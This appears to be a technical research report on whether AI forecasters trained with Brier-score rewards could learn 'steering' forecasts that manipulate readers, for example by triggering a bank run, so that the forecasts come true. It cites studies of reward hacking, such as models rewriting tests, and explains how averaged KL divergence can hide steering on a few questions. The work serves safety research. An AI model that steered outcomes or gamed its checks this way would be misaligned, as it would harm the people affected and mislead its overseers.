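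None of these experiments involved forecasting, and their conditions differed from it in several ways. The documents described AI systems, or Claude by name, and the researchers then tested models in that role. Text about steering mostly describes bankers, short sellers and politicians, so a model would have to apply it to itself or be asked to write like them. The documents were also far more concentrated than accounts of steering are likely to be in ordinary text. *Alignment Pretraining* spelled out the misaligned option, whereas a forecaster who sets out to steer has to work out how readers will react and which forecast would exploit that reaction. The experiments make it plausible that text about steering changes how likely a pretrained model is to steer, but they aren't enough to predict the size of the change, or even to reliably predict its direction.

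### What does a forecasting prompt evoke?

Typical forecasting prompts seem unlikely to make a model write like a campaigner. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reproduces examples that instruct the model to work through some steps, check whether its estimate is too confident and finish with "Forecast: X%". In pretraining text, such language is typical of forecasting tournaments, where most forecasts have little influence on events. A prompt for a newspaper column on the same question would draw on different writing.

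The tournament wording isn't entirely safe, however. One of the prompts gives the model the goal of minimising its Brier scores once the outcomes are known. This is a normal instruction for a careful forecaster, but steering outcomes towards the forecasts also serves that goal. A model that could connect the goal with what it had read about influential forecasts would have a reason to steer, even without further training.

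A prompt might also describe a forecaster whose predictions always come true. It's often unclear from text whether such a forecaster foresaw events or influenced them, so a model imitating one could do either, even without recognising itself as the forecaster.

### Being able to persuade and being inclined to

Models are now very good at persuading people when asked to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared and could win cash prizes, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters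 did.

Steering requires readers to act as well as agree, so the fourth experiment is more relevant. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. The effects of persuasion fade. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading offers little protection when the event comes soon, as in a bank run, which can be over in days.

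These figures measure how well models can persuade when told to, but the pretrained prior depends on what a model does when nobody asks it to persuade. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment also lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than most people spend reading a forecast.

Whether models persuade without being told to depends on what counts as persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether a model with no instruction to persuade would try to change the mind of a simulated user who doubted a claim. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, never did so for claims that were uncontroversially harmful. Altering its internal activity to make it more "evil", flattering or prone to making things up didn't significantly change its overall behaviour. But *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) found persuasive strategies, mostly appeals to logic or numerical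 evidence, in virtually all everyday conversations in which users sought information or advice. By that broader standard, almost any forecast with written reasons is persuasive, though that alone doesn't make it a steering forecast.

### Numbers and written rationales

If readers see only "Forecast: 90%", only the number can steer them. Any hidden reasoning the model writes first can affect the event only through that number.

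A model can steer an outcome with a bare number without knowing anything about steering. Suppose the evidence points to a 30% chance that a bank will fail, and any published forecast of 60% or more starts a run that raises the chance to 90%. Even a forecast of exactly 60% has an expected Brier loss of 0.18, better than the 0.21 for an honest 30%. A model whose forecasts vary enough can produce such a forecast by chance. If its sampled forecasts follow a bell curve around 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 6.7% of them are high enough to start the run. With a standard deviation of 10 points, only 0.13% are. Fine-tuning on calibrated forecasts should make this rarer if it reduces the spread of the model's forecasts.

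A published rationale gives a forecast another way to affect the outcome, because two articles can give the same probability and leave depositors in very different moods. The rationale's length may matter a good deal. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a system to about 55 words per message and made it wait as long as a human would, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, a full report has much more room than a one-line forecast for the claims that seem to persuade people.

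Those claims don't have to be true. Across the conditions in the policy experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Scoring the final probability also doesn't penalise a false claim in the rationale if the probability scores well.

Fine-tuning can also make rationales plainer, but only if the training examples include plain rationales. If the examples pair questions with only numbers, the model's style of explanation would still come mainly from earlier training. Choosing examples by their accuracy can also let steering forecasts through. Forecasts about things no one can influence, such as the weather, would avoid that problem, but they might teach the model little about how to write about banks.

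### Comparing sealed and published forecasts

There appears to be no published measurement of how likely pretrained models are to write steering forecasts. A fairly direct test would give a model the same questions under two prompts. In one, the model would be told that its forecast will stay sealed until the event is over. In the other, it would be told that the forecast will be published immediately to people who can affect the event. The prompts would otherwise be identical, including any description of how those people respond to forecasts.

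Even an honest forecaster may answer differently when a forecast will be public. If drivers avoid a road after reading a forecast of heavy traffic, the public forecast should give a lower probability of a jam. The bank example from the first section is a cleaner test. The right answer is 0.3 if the forecast is sealed, and both 0.3 and 0.9 are accurate if it is published, so honesty gives no reason to abandon 0.3. If the model answers 0.9 more often when told that depositors will read the forecast, it favours the forecast that scores better by causing a failure. Questions about eclipses or rain would be a control, because any difference there must come from the wording of the prompts or from chance.

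Researchers also need to compare rationales separately. They could show one group of readers sealed rationales and another group published ones, all ending in the same probability, and measure whether one group is more likely to withdraw its money. Asking another model to rate how persuasive the rationales sound would be cheaper, but it wouldn't measure what readers do, which is what steering depends on.

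*Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) offers a template for the sealed-versus-published test. In that study, a model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and scored their sentiment or the competition the company faced. Only one of the two prompts mentioned that the scores would later help to predict share returns or earnings. The sealed-versus-published test would likewise vary only what the model is told about the use of its output. Park's untested idea of casting the forecaster as a market participant is closer to the test in subject.

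The test would need many samples. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) compared predictions made with and without an incentive, using 5,400 in each condition. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with the incentive, but chance could plausibly explain the gap (p = 0.089). Predictions about the same questions by the same models aren't independent, so the statistical test used the averages of nine runs per condition. Even with independent samples, a test would need roughly 2,300 forecasts per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a steering rate of 1% from one of 2%. If steering forecasts appear once in a thousand samples, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

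If the model gives its forecast as a bare number, without reasoning first, researchers with access to its token probabilities can read off the probability of "90%" directly, however small it is. They could measure this in the base model, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning to see which stage changed it. A base model may not follow instructions about secrecy, so its prompts would have to look like documents, for example a confidential memo in one condition and a press release in the other. Researchers would need several versions of each, because press releases differ from memos in much more than who reads them.

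## How rare can a steering forecast be and still be reinforced?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model produces during training. Suppose training samples eight forecasts on each of 10,000 questions, or 80,000 in total. A behaviour with a starting probability of 0.1% per forecast would appear about 80 times. One with a probability of one in a million would have only about an 8% chance of appearing at all. For a 95% chance of at least one appearance, the starting probability must be at least about one in 27,000.

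Those figures hold only if every question offers a chance to steer. If readers can influence only 1% of the events (an invented figure), only 800 of the samples offer that chance, and a behaviour with a prior of 0.1% has a 55% chance of appearing even once. The sampling temperature also matters, because a temperature below 1 shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. Some researchers train this way. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), for example, used a temperature of 0.7. If a model chooses between two tokens and one has a probability of 0.1%, a temperature of 0.7 cuts that probability to about 0.005%, or four appearances in 80,000 samples instead of 80.

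Coverage is the extent to which the starting model makes a behaviour likely enough to be sampled in training. These examples show that it depends on the questions and the number of samples as well as the model.

### Changing the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much a behaviour's starting probability matters by changing it. The target behaviour was producing one exact film quote, the line about life being like a box of chocolates. They made two new versions of each of four models. They fine-tuned one on a mixture of 20% target quote and 80% other film quotes to make it more likely to produce the quote, and trained the other against the quote to make it less likely. They then trained all the versions, including the unmodified models, using reinforcement learning with a sparse reward,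 given only when an output contained the full quote.

The table gives the probability of the quote before and after reinforcement learning, estimated from 10,000 samples.

| Model | Probability raised first | Unmodified | Probability lowered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
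| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The rows give the cleanest evidence, because each compares versions of the same model. Every version that started at 8% or more learned the quote almost perfectly, and every version that started at zero stayed there. The middle column is harder to interpret, because the unmodified models differ in size and training as well as in starting probability. The unmodified model that started at 3.52% trained for about 40 steps before its reward began to rise. The increase from 0.48% to 10.0%, which Clay and colleagues count as a failure, would be a serious problem if developers wanted to avoid the behaviour, and a longer run might have raised it further.

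These numbers don't give a threshold that applies to other tasks. A starting rate of 3.52% was enough for the film quote, but on a competition mathematics problem, an unmodified model that started at 3.92% reached only 10.2% with a sparse reward. A behaviour can also be possible even if its observed rate is zero. One with a true rate of 0.03% would be missing from 10,000 samples about one time in twenty.

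### When partial success earns reward

A dense reward gives credit for partial success, so training can improve a model before it has produced the full target. For the film quote, Clay and colleagues gave an output a higher score the fewer single-character changes it needed to match the target. The model that started at 0.48% reached 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the sparse reward. The model that started at 0.31% reached 7.0%. For the mathematics problem, another language model checked which of five milestones each answer had reached, and later milestones earned more reward. The unmodified model's success rate rose to 92.2%.

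The dense reward still failed for the models that started at zero. On the mathematics problem, the version trained against the right answer raised its average reward to about 0.6 without ever giving that answer. The reward scheme gave exactly 0.6 for completing all five milestones, or for answering 118 when the right answer was 117, so the model could get most of the reward without answering correctly. Clay and colleagues conclude that a good dense reward can teach behaviours the starting model almost never shows, but in all their successes the starting model already showed the behaviour at a measurable rate.

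The Brier score is a dense reward for accuracy, since a forecast slightly nearer the truth scores slightly better. It gives less reliable guidance toward steering. The previous section's bank fails with probability 0.3 unless a forecast of 0.6 or more starts a run. As the forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.59, the expected loss rises from 0.21 to 0.29, because the forecast becomes less accurate without changing what depositors do. At 0.6 the loss drops to 0.18. Small steps up from 0.3 therefore lower the reward, so training has to sample a forecast of at least 0.6 before it can reinforce steering.

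Where depositors respond gradually, training can sometimes reach a steering forecast in small steps. In the bank-run formula of Oesterheld and colleagues, a forecaster who starts at the fixed point of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24. The loss falls to 0.20 at a forecast of 0.7, 0.15 at 0.8, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 1 (this report's calculation). Training could therefore lower the loss step by step without sampling a forecast far from 0.6 at the start. From the fixed point of 0.1, however, the loss first rises, so the forecaster faces a gap like the one in the previous example.

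### Which habit wins

A model can usually answer a question in several ways, and training favours some over others. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematics data. Each set of worked solutions had a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which set a model was copying. They then rewarded correct answers to school mathematics questions and tracked how the models' use of each format changed.

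One format usually took over within the first pass through the questions, but it was not always the most common one at the start. In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of answers initially used the format of a dataset called OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% used that of TinyGSM, whose solutions are short programs. TinyGSM answers were more often correct, and they soon displaced the rest. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, its format took over instead. The initial shares were similar and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, so overall accuracy fell. Model size also affected which format took over. A model with a billion parameters shifted to solutions in ordinary language, although these were initially its rarest kind and less accurate than TinyGSM answers.

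So a steering style can displace the ordinary one even if it starts with a modest share, and a better average score makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A starting share of 28% is far from rare, though, so the experiment is better evidence about how established habits compete than about how new ones are discovered.

An alarming style that scores well on forecasts about banks would score badly on forecasts about eclipses, which alarm can't change. This protects against steering only if the model has to use one style for every topic, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that it may not have to. They taught a model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, each suited to one of two kinds of puzzle, and at first it chose between them at random. After reinforcement learning with groups of eight, it matched the method to the puzzle and got at least 95% right on both kinds. Models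 taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60% overall, and the researchers saw no new methods emerge. A forecaster could similarly learn to write plainly about eclipses and alarmingly about banks, and a test that averaged over all topics might not detect the difference.

There is some evidence from chess that training can promote rarer behaviour. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised the correct move into the model's top three when its initial probability was below 5%. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. But 5% is 50 times the 0.1% prior in the opening example.

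### A trace in the fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning can raise a rare behaviour's probability just enough for reinforcement learning to find it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a number puzzle that a model solves by editing two files, one containing the problem and the other the test. The model can find an expression that reaches the target number, or it can cheat by changing the numbers or rewriting the test so that it always passes.

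Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of those had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked for that. Fine-tuning on this data left the models' cheating rate near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised it sharply in some of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely token, and on 85% with ordinary sampling. Without the fine-tuning, the same model didn't learn to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly.

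The small number of examples also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the target to a number it could reach.

A trace of cheating was not always necessary or sufficient for a model to learn to cheat. Two of the eight models learned without it, and Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even with it. The researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. With 5%, all three models were slowest to start cheating, and two of them also cheated least in the end.

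The cheating examples got into the data because they passed the test, much as steering forecasts can get into fine-tuning data chosen by Brier score. A steering forecast would be harder to remove, because a rewritten test can be found by comparing the files, but a forecast's score doesn't show whether the forecast influenced the outcome or only predicted it. However, cheating was also rewarded more than steering would be. A rewritten test passes every time, while the bank forecast of 0.9 gains only 0.12 on average and sometimes scores very badly.

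Even a measured starting rate doesn't determine when a behaviour will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding tasks that had a loophole and recorded, for 325 runs, when at least half of a model's samples first exploited it. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach that point than others that cheated less. The timing also varied between runs with identical settings and depended on the learning rate. Cheating took over earlier when training moved from easy questions to hard ones, and when more samples were drawn per question. Larger groups of samples are more likely to include a rare behaviour alongside the usual one. If 0.1% of samples show the behaviour, a group of eight contains it 0.8% of the time and a group of 64 contains it 6% of the time. A low steering rate before training is therefore somewhat reassuring, but a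 developer would need to keep measuring it.

### Numbers and rationales

Sampling can produce almost any number. Suppose that one forecast in 1,000 is a random whole percentage from 0 to 100, perhaps because the model misreads the question. About 32 of 80,000 forecasts would then be 60% or higher by accident, enough to start the run in the example above if they were all about such banks. Ordinary variation around an honest estimate would add more.

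Training can reinforce any rationale that would move readers enough, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all such rationales. One exact wording is far rarer. If each token of a 200-token argument has a probability of one half, that argument appears about once in 10⁶⁰ samples. The total could be large for a frightening paragraph about a bank, but it is probably much smaller for an argument that has to do several things at once. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of rationales are alarming, 5% of those name something readers can do at once, and 10% of those end in a forecast of 0.9. Then one rationale in 10,000 meets all three requirements, or about eight in 80,000 samples. If the argument must also contain a detail found in only 1% of such rationales, its prior probability drops to one in a million, and it would probably not appear in those 80,000 samples at all.

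A model that can do each part of a task may still never combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions, and two of the three models stayed at zero. After fine-tuning on 100 combined examples, one of those two started at 6.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 45.2%.

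The third model, Gemma-3-1B, rose from zero to 47.6% without any combined examples. Qu found that before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 samples. Its results on the test problems had not revealed this ability. A rate far below the 0.31% that barely grew in the film-quote experiment can therefore sometimes be enough for reinforcement to work, perhaps because solving one problem helps with others.

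By the same reasoning, a model may know how bank runs start and how to write persuasively without ever combining them in a forecast. Training might still produce such a forecast in stages if incomplete versions earn some reward. A mildly alarming paragraph could gain a little reward, become common, and make a more specific argument more likely in later samples. This depends on readers responding to mild alarm. If only a complete and convincing argument moves them, the reward for persuasion is sparse.

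### Does a sampled steering forecast gain?

A steering forecast can appear during training and still lose reward. The result depends on how the outcomes arise, which the bank example can show. Take the first section's group of eight forecasts, one at 0.9 and seven at 0.3. The advantage of the 0.9 forecast over the group's average is

r₀.₉ − (r₀.₉ + 7r₀.₃)/8 = ⅞(r₀.₉ − r₀.₃),

where r₀.₉ and r₀.₃ are the expected rewards of the two kinds of forecast, and there is no further scaling. If the bank fails, a forecast of 0.9 earns −0.01 and one of 0.3 earns −0.49. If it survives, they earn −0.81 and −0.09. The table shows this report's calculation for three arrangements.

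| How outcomes arise | Probability of failure | Expected reward of 0.9 | Expected reward of 0.3 | Advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast has its own readers and outcome | 0.9 after a forecast of 0.9, 0.3 after a forecast of 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.21 | +0.105 |
| One of the eight, chosen at random, is published and affects a single shared outcome | 0.375 | −0.51 | −0.24 | −0.236 |
| Forecasts have no effect | 0.3 | −0.57 | −0.21 | −0.315 |

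In the middle row, the 0.9 forecast has a one-in-eight chance of publication, so the bank fails with probability ⅛ × 0.9 + ⅞ × 0.3 = 0.375. The expected reward of the 0.9 forecast is 0.375 × (−0.01) + 0.625 × (−0.81) = −0.51, and that of each 0.3 forecast is 0.375 × (−0.49) + 0.625 × (−0.09) = −0.24. The calculation for the bottom row is the same, but with a failure probability of 0.3.

When each forecast has its own outcome, as in a simulation, training rewards steering from its first appearance. The bank fails after nine in ten of the 0.9 forecasts, and each time the forecast scores higher than all the others in its group. When the bank survives, the forecast loses on average three times as much as it gains from each failure. Over 80 appearances, the average advantage would be more than four times the variation expected from chance, so training would have a fairly clear signal.

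When all the forecasts share one outcome, as they would for one real bank, the published forecast affects how every forecast scores. If someone publishes a 0.3 and depositors stay calm, the unpublished 0.9 scores badly. If the 0.9 is published with probability s, the bank fails with probability 0.3 + 0.6s, and the advantage of the 0.9 is 0.63s − 0.315, which is positive only when s is more than one half. At s = 1, for example because a newspaper always prints the most alarming forecast, the advantage is +0.315. This is three times the advantage with separate outcomes, because the bank run also makes all seven forecasts of 0.3 score badly.

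Publishing a random forecast from the group therefore discourages rare steering forecasts and reinforces common ones. A single 0.9 in the group has an advantage of −0.236. With four, the advantage is zero, and with five, each has an advantage of about 0.034. To be reinforced, steering forecasts have to make up most of the group or be published more often than random selection would allow.

Standard GRPO lowers that threshold by dividing by the spread of rewards. When one forecast of 0.9 is grouped with seven of 0.3 and all eight share an outcome, this division makes the 0.9's gain after a failure equal to its loss after a survival. The 0.9 then gains on average whenever failure is more likely than survival, which happens once its chance of publication exceeds one third. If publication is random, three steering forecasts in a group of eight are enough.

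## What does a KL penalty do to samples the pretrained model already produces?

Once training samples a steering forecast that scores well, it makes similar forecasts more common. With a KL penalty, each increase also adds to the penalty, and at some point a further increase would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. That point can be calculated exactly for an ideal policy, which maximises expected reward minus the penalty and can give any output any probability. Real training may not reach it, for reasons the next section covers.

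### The best policy under the penalty

Write π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability of an output y, π(y) for the trained policy's probability, and r(y) for the output's average reward. Suppose training shifts a little probability from output b to output a. For each unit of probability moved, expected reward changes by r(a) − r(b). The penalty changes by β times the difference between ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) and ln(π(b)/π₀(b)). At the best policy no shift can help, so these changes must be equal for every pair of outputs:

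r(a) − r(b) = β [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))].

This holds for every pair only if ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. Undoing the logarithm gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a proof that any other policy falls short of the best policy by β times its KL divergence from the best policy, so there is only one optimum.

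*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and says language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the KL-penalized optimum as the result of Bayesian updating, which revises a belief in light of evidence. The reference policy is the prior belief, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the optimum is the revised belief. In their derivation, the evidence is the statement that an output is "optimal", which is true with probability exp(reward) when β is 1. This requires rewards of zero or less, and a negative Brier score always meets that condition.

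In the bank example, the average rewards are −0.21 for a forecast of 0.3 and −0.09 for a forecast of 0.9. With a beta of 1, the statement would be true of the 0.3 forecast with probability 0.81 and of the 0.9 forecast with probability 0.91, which is weak evidence for 0.9. Because the rewards are divided by beta, a smaller beta makes the evidence stronger. With a beta of 0.01, the evidence favours 0.9 by about 163,000 to 1.

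Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several that tie, even if the reward captures exactly what people want. The penalty makes the best policy a reweighted version of the original model, which keeps some of that model's variety. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

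### What changes and what stays the same

An output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, because no multiplier can raise it, so training with the penalty can't introduce a behaviour that the reference policy completely lacks. This limit seldom applies, because a language model normally gives every possible token at least a tiny probability. The formula then leaves every output with some probability too, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) notes, so the penalty also stops training from completely removing a behaviour.

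Suppose 0.1% of the pretrained model's forecasts about the bank are 0.9, and depositors ignore all forecasts. A forecast of 0.9 then scores 0.36 worse than one of 0.3. At a beta of 0.05, the best policy makes forecasts of 0.9 about 1,300 times rarer, or a little under one in a million. That would be negligible for a forecaster that answers a few thousand questions. But *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that a one-in-a-million failure is a serious risk when a model may answer billions of queries.

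Outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds at every value of beta. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) apply this in *Wrong the Same Way* to an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. At the optimum, accepted answers to a question are more common than under the reference policy, but the same proportion of them are wrong.

Training on historical questions would therefore leave some persuasive habits unchanged. A calm rationale and an alarming one that end in the same probability earn the same reward, because nobody can act on either to change the outcome. If 5% of the rationales that ended in 0.3 were alarming before training, 5% of them still are at the optimum. On live questions, the ratio between the probabilities of a true rationale and a false one also stays the same if both end in the same number and lead depositors to withdraw equally often.

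A difference in reward between two outputs multiplies the odds of the better-scoring one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is that difference. (Odds are the probability of one thing divided by the probability of the alternative, so a probability of 0.1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 999.) *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives this rule and points out a danger: if the reward is higher for the worse of two images, the best policy under the penalty shifts towards the worse one.

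The same rule favours the most persuasive rationales. Suppose some strong, alarming rationales for a forecast of 0.9 raise the bank's chance of failure to 90%, while weaker ones raise it only to 60%. The expected loss is 0.09 for the strong rationales and 0.33 for the weak ones, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary forecast of 0.3. At a beta of 0.02, the odds of a strong rationale against a weak one increase by a factor of about 163,000. Even if only one alarming rationale in 100 was strong at the start, almost all alarming rationales would be strong at the optimum.

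### The bank example

The table applies the rule to the choice between 0.3 and 0.9, where the gap is 0.12. It assumes each forecast has its own readers and outcome, because a shared outcome would change the gap. The last two columns give the share of forecasts that, at the optimum, steer the outcome, for two starting shares (this report's calculation).

| Beta | Odds of steering multiplied by | Share, starting from 0.1% | Share, starting from one in a million |
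|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.33% | 0.0003% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 1.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.02 | 403 | 28.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 162,755 | 99.4% | 14.0% |

If the two forecasts earned the same reward, the share would stay at 0.1% in every row.

The outcome is very sensitive to beta. If steering forecasts start at 0.1% of samples, lowering beta from 0.05 to 0.01 raises their share from about one in 90 to almost all. Beta divides the reward gap inside an exponential, so halving beta squares the multiplier. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the penalty is weak, such concentration is often the optimum of the objective and not a failure of the training method.

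Only the ratio of the reward gap to beta matters, so no value of beta is strong or weak in itself. With a beta of 0.02, steering grows to 28.8% when the gap is 0.12. For the earlier bank that panicked at any forecast of 0.6 or more, the gap for a forecast of exactly 0.6 was only 0.03, so the same beta would hold steering to 0.45%. A developer who doubled all the rewards would also have to double beta to get the same effect.

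A policy can gain little by moving to the optimum, even when the optimum is far from the reference. At a beta of 0.02, moving from 0.1% steering to the optimal 28.8% raises expected reward by about 0.034, but the KL penalty offsets 0.028 of that. The net gain from moving to the optimum is therefore less than 0.007. At a beta of 0.01, it is about 0.05.

### Why rarity costs so little

We can also calculate how large the KL divergence becomes when training makes a rare behaviour common. Suppose steering starts at 0.1% of samples and training raises it to half. Each steering sample is now 500 times as probable as before and contributes ln(500), or about 6.2 nats. Each ordinary sample is about half as probable and contributes about −0.69 nats. The KL divergence is the average over all samples, about 2.8 nats.

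If steering starts at one in a million, the same calculation gives 6.2 nats. Making a behaviour common therefore takes only a little over twice as much KL divergence when it starts out 1,000 times rarer. If steering starts at 10%, the figure is 0.5 nats.

The penalty grows this slowly because it depends on the logarithm of how much more probable an output has become. A tenfold increase adds the same 2.3 nats per steering forecast, whether the share rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from 1% to 10%. The early increases also add very little to the average penalty because they affect so few samples. Going from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds about 0.00001 nats to that average.

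A reward gap of 0.12 at a beta of 0.01 raises the log-odds of steering by 12 nats, enough to make steering the majority from any starting share above about one in 163,000. At a beta of 0.02, the increase is 6 nats and the starting share must be above about one in 400. At a beta of 0.05, the starting share must be above about one in 12.

So the penalty is easiest to overcome for behaviour that pretraining already made plausible, and it is very effective against outputs that are extremely improbable under the reference policy. The exact 200-token argument in the previous section had a starting probability of about one in 10⁶⁰. Making it half of all samples would require a KL divergence of about 68 nats. At a beta of 0.01, a reward gap of 0.12 would raise its probability only to about one in 10⁵⁵. A meaningless string of tokens that a reward model mistakenly scored highly could be just as improbable,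 and the penalty would stop it in the same way. But an alarming paragraph about a bank is ordinary prose, and the many different paragraphs that could start a bank run may together be fairly common.

This also means that when beta is small, a low starting rate protects against a behaviour mainly by keeping it out of the training samples. If the table's beta were halved from 0.01 to 0.005, steering would rise from a starting rate of one in a million to more than 99.9% at the optimum. But the previous section's 80,000 training samples would probably not include a single steering forecast.

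### Selecting the best of many samples

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward. It draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest, with no training. The distribution of selected outputs is itself a policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is a useful comparison for the penalties above.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this divergence is at most ln(N) − (N − 1)/N, a formula researchers had often treated as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With a large N, selection almost always returns the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln(2), or 0.69 nats, although the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when N is small enough that the same output is unlikely to be drawn twice,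 as is common with long texts that all score differently.

For an N of 1,000, the limit is about 5.9 nats, more than twice the 2.8 nats needed to raise steering from 0.1% to half of all samples. A divergence that developers might accept from ordinary selection is therefore large enough to hide a rare behaviour becoming common.

Best-of-1,000 sampling would itself amplify steering in the bank example. If it could rank forecasts by their average reward, it would return a forecast of 0.9 whenever at least one of the 1,000 samples was 0.9, which happens 63% of the time. The true divergence would be 3.7 nats, and the resulting distribution would also be the optimum under a KL penalty with a beta of about 0.016. In practice, it would have to rank forecasts by single outcomes, perhaps from a simulation. A forecast of 0.9 would then be selected only if its own bank failed, which lowers the chance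 of returning 0.9 to about 59%.

Best-of-N selection can't make any output more than N times as probable, a safeguard the KL penalty lacks. Best-of-1,000 therefore raises a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 0.1%, while the penalised optimum at a beta of 0.01 raises it to 14%. The safeguard weakens if developers train a model on the selected outputs and then select again from the new model. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-N outputs to fine-tune Llama 2, so one round of this is realistic.

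*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softened version of best-of-N that draws N samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/β) in the notation used here. This is best-of-N when β is very small and ordinary sampling from the reference policy when β is very large. With β fixed, it approaches the optimum under the KL penalty as N grows.

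This can be used to estimate a penalty's effect before any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximated the optimum by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. A developer with simulated readers could do the same for forecasts and try several values of beta on one set of samples. A steering forecast with a starting probability of 0.1% would appear about eight times among 8,192 samples. One with a probability of one in a million would be missing from 99% of such sets, and its estimated probability would be zero in those sets, whatever its probability at the true optimum.

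### Near the prior and amplified at once

The ideal trained policy can stay close to the pretrained model and still amplify its steering forecasts, because the KL divergence is an average over everything the policy produces. In the bank example, at a beta of 0.05, the ideal policy is only 0.016 nats from the reference policy, yet steering forecasts are 11 times as common. About 99% of the forecasts are the same ordinary ones as before, and they add little to the divergence.

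Averaging over questions can hide a large change on a few of them. The ideal policy adjusts to each prompt separately, so it can steer on questions about banks and leave its other answers unchanged. At a beta of 0.01, it steers in 99.4% of its forecasts about the bank, and its divergence on that question is 6.8 nats. If only one question in 100 (an invented figure) gives it a chance to steer, and its other answers don't change, the average is 0.07 nats per question. A developer who saw only that average might reasonably conclude that training had barely changed the model.

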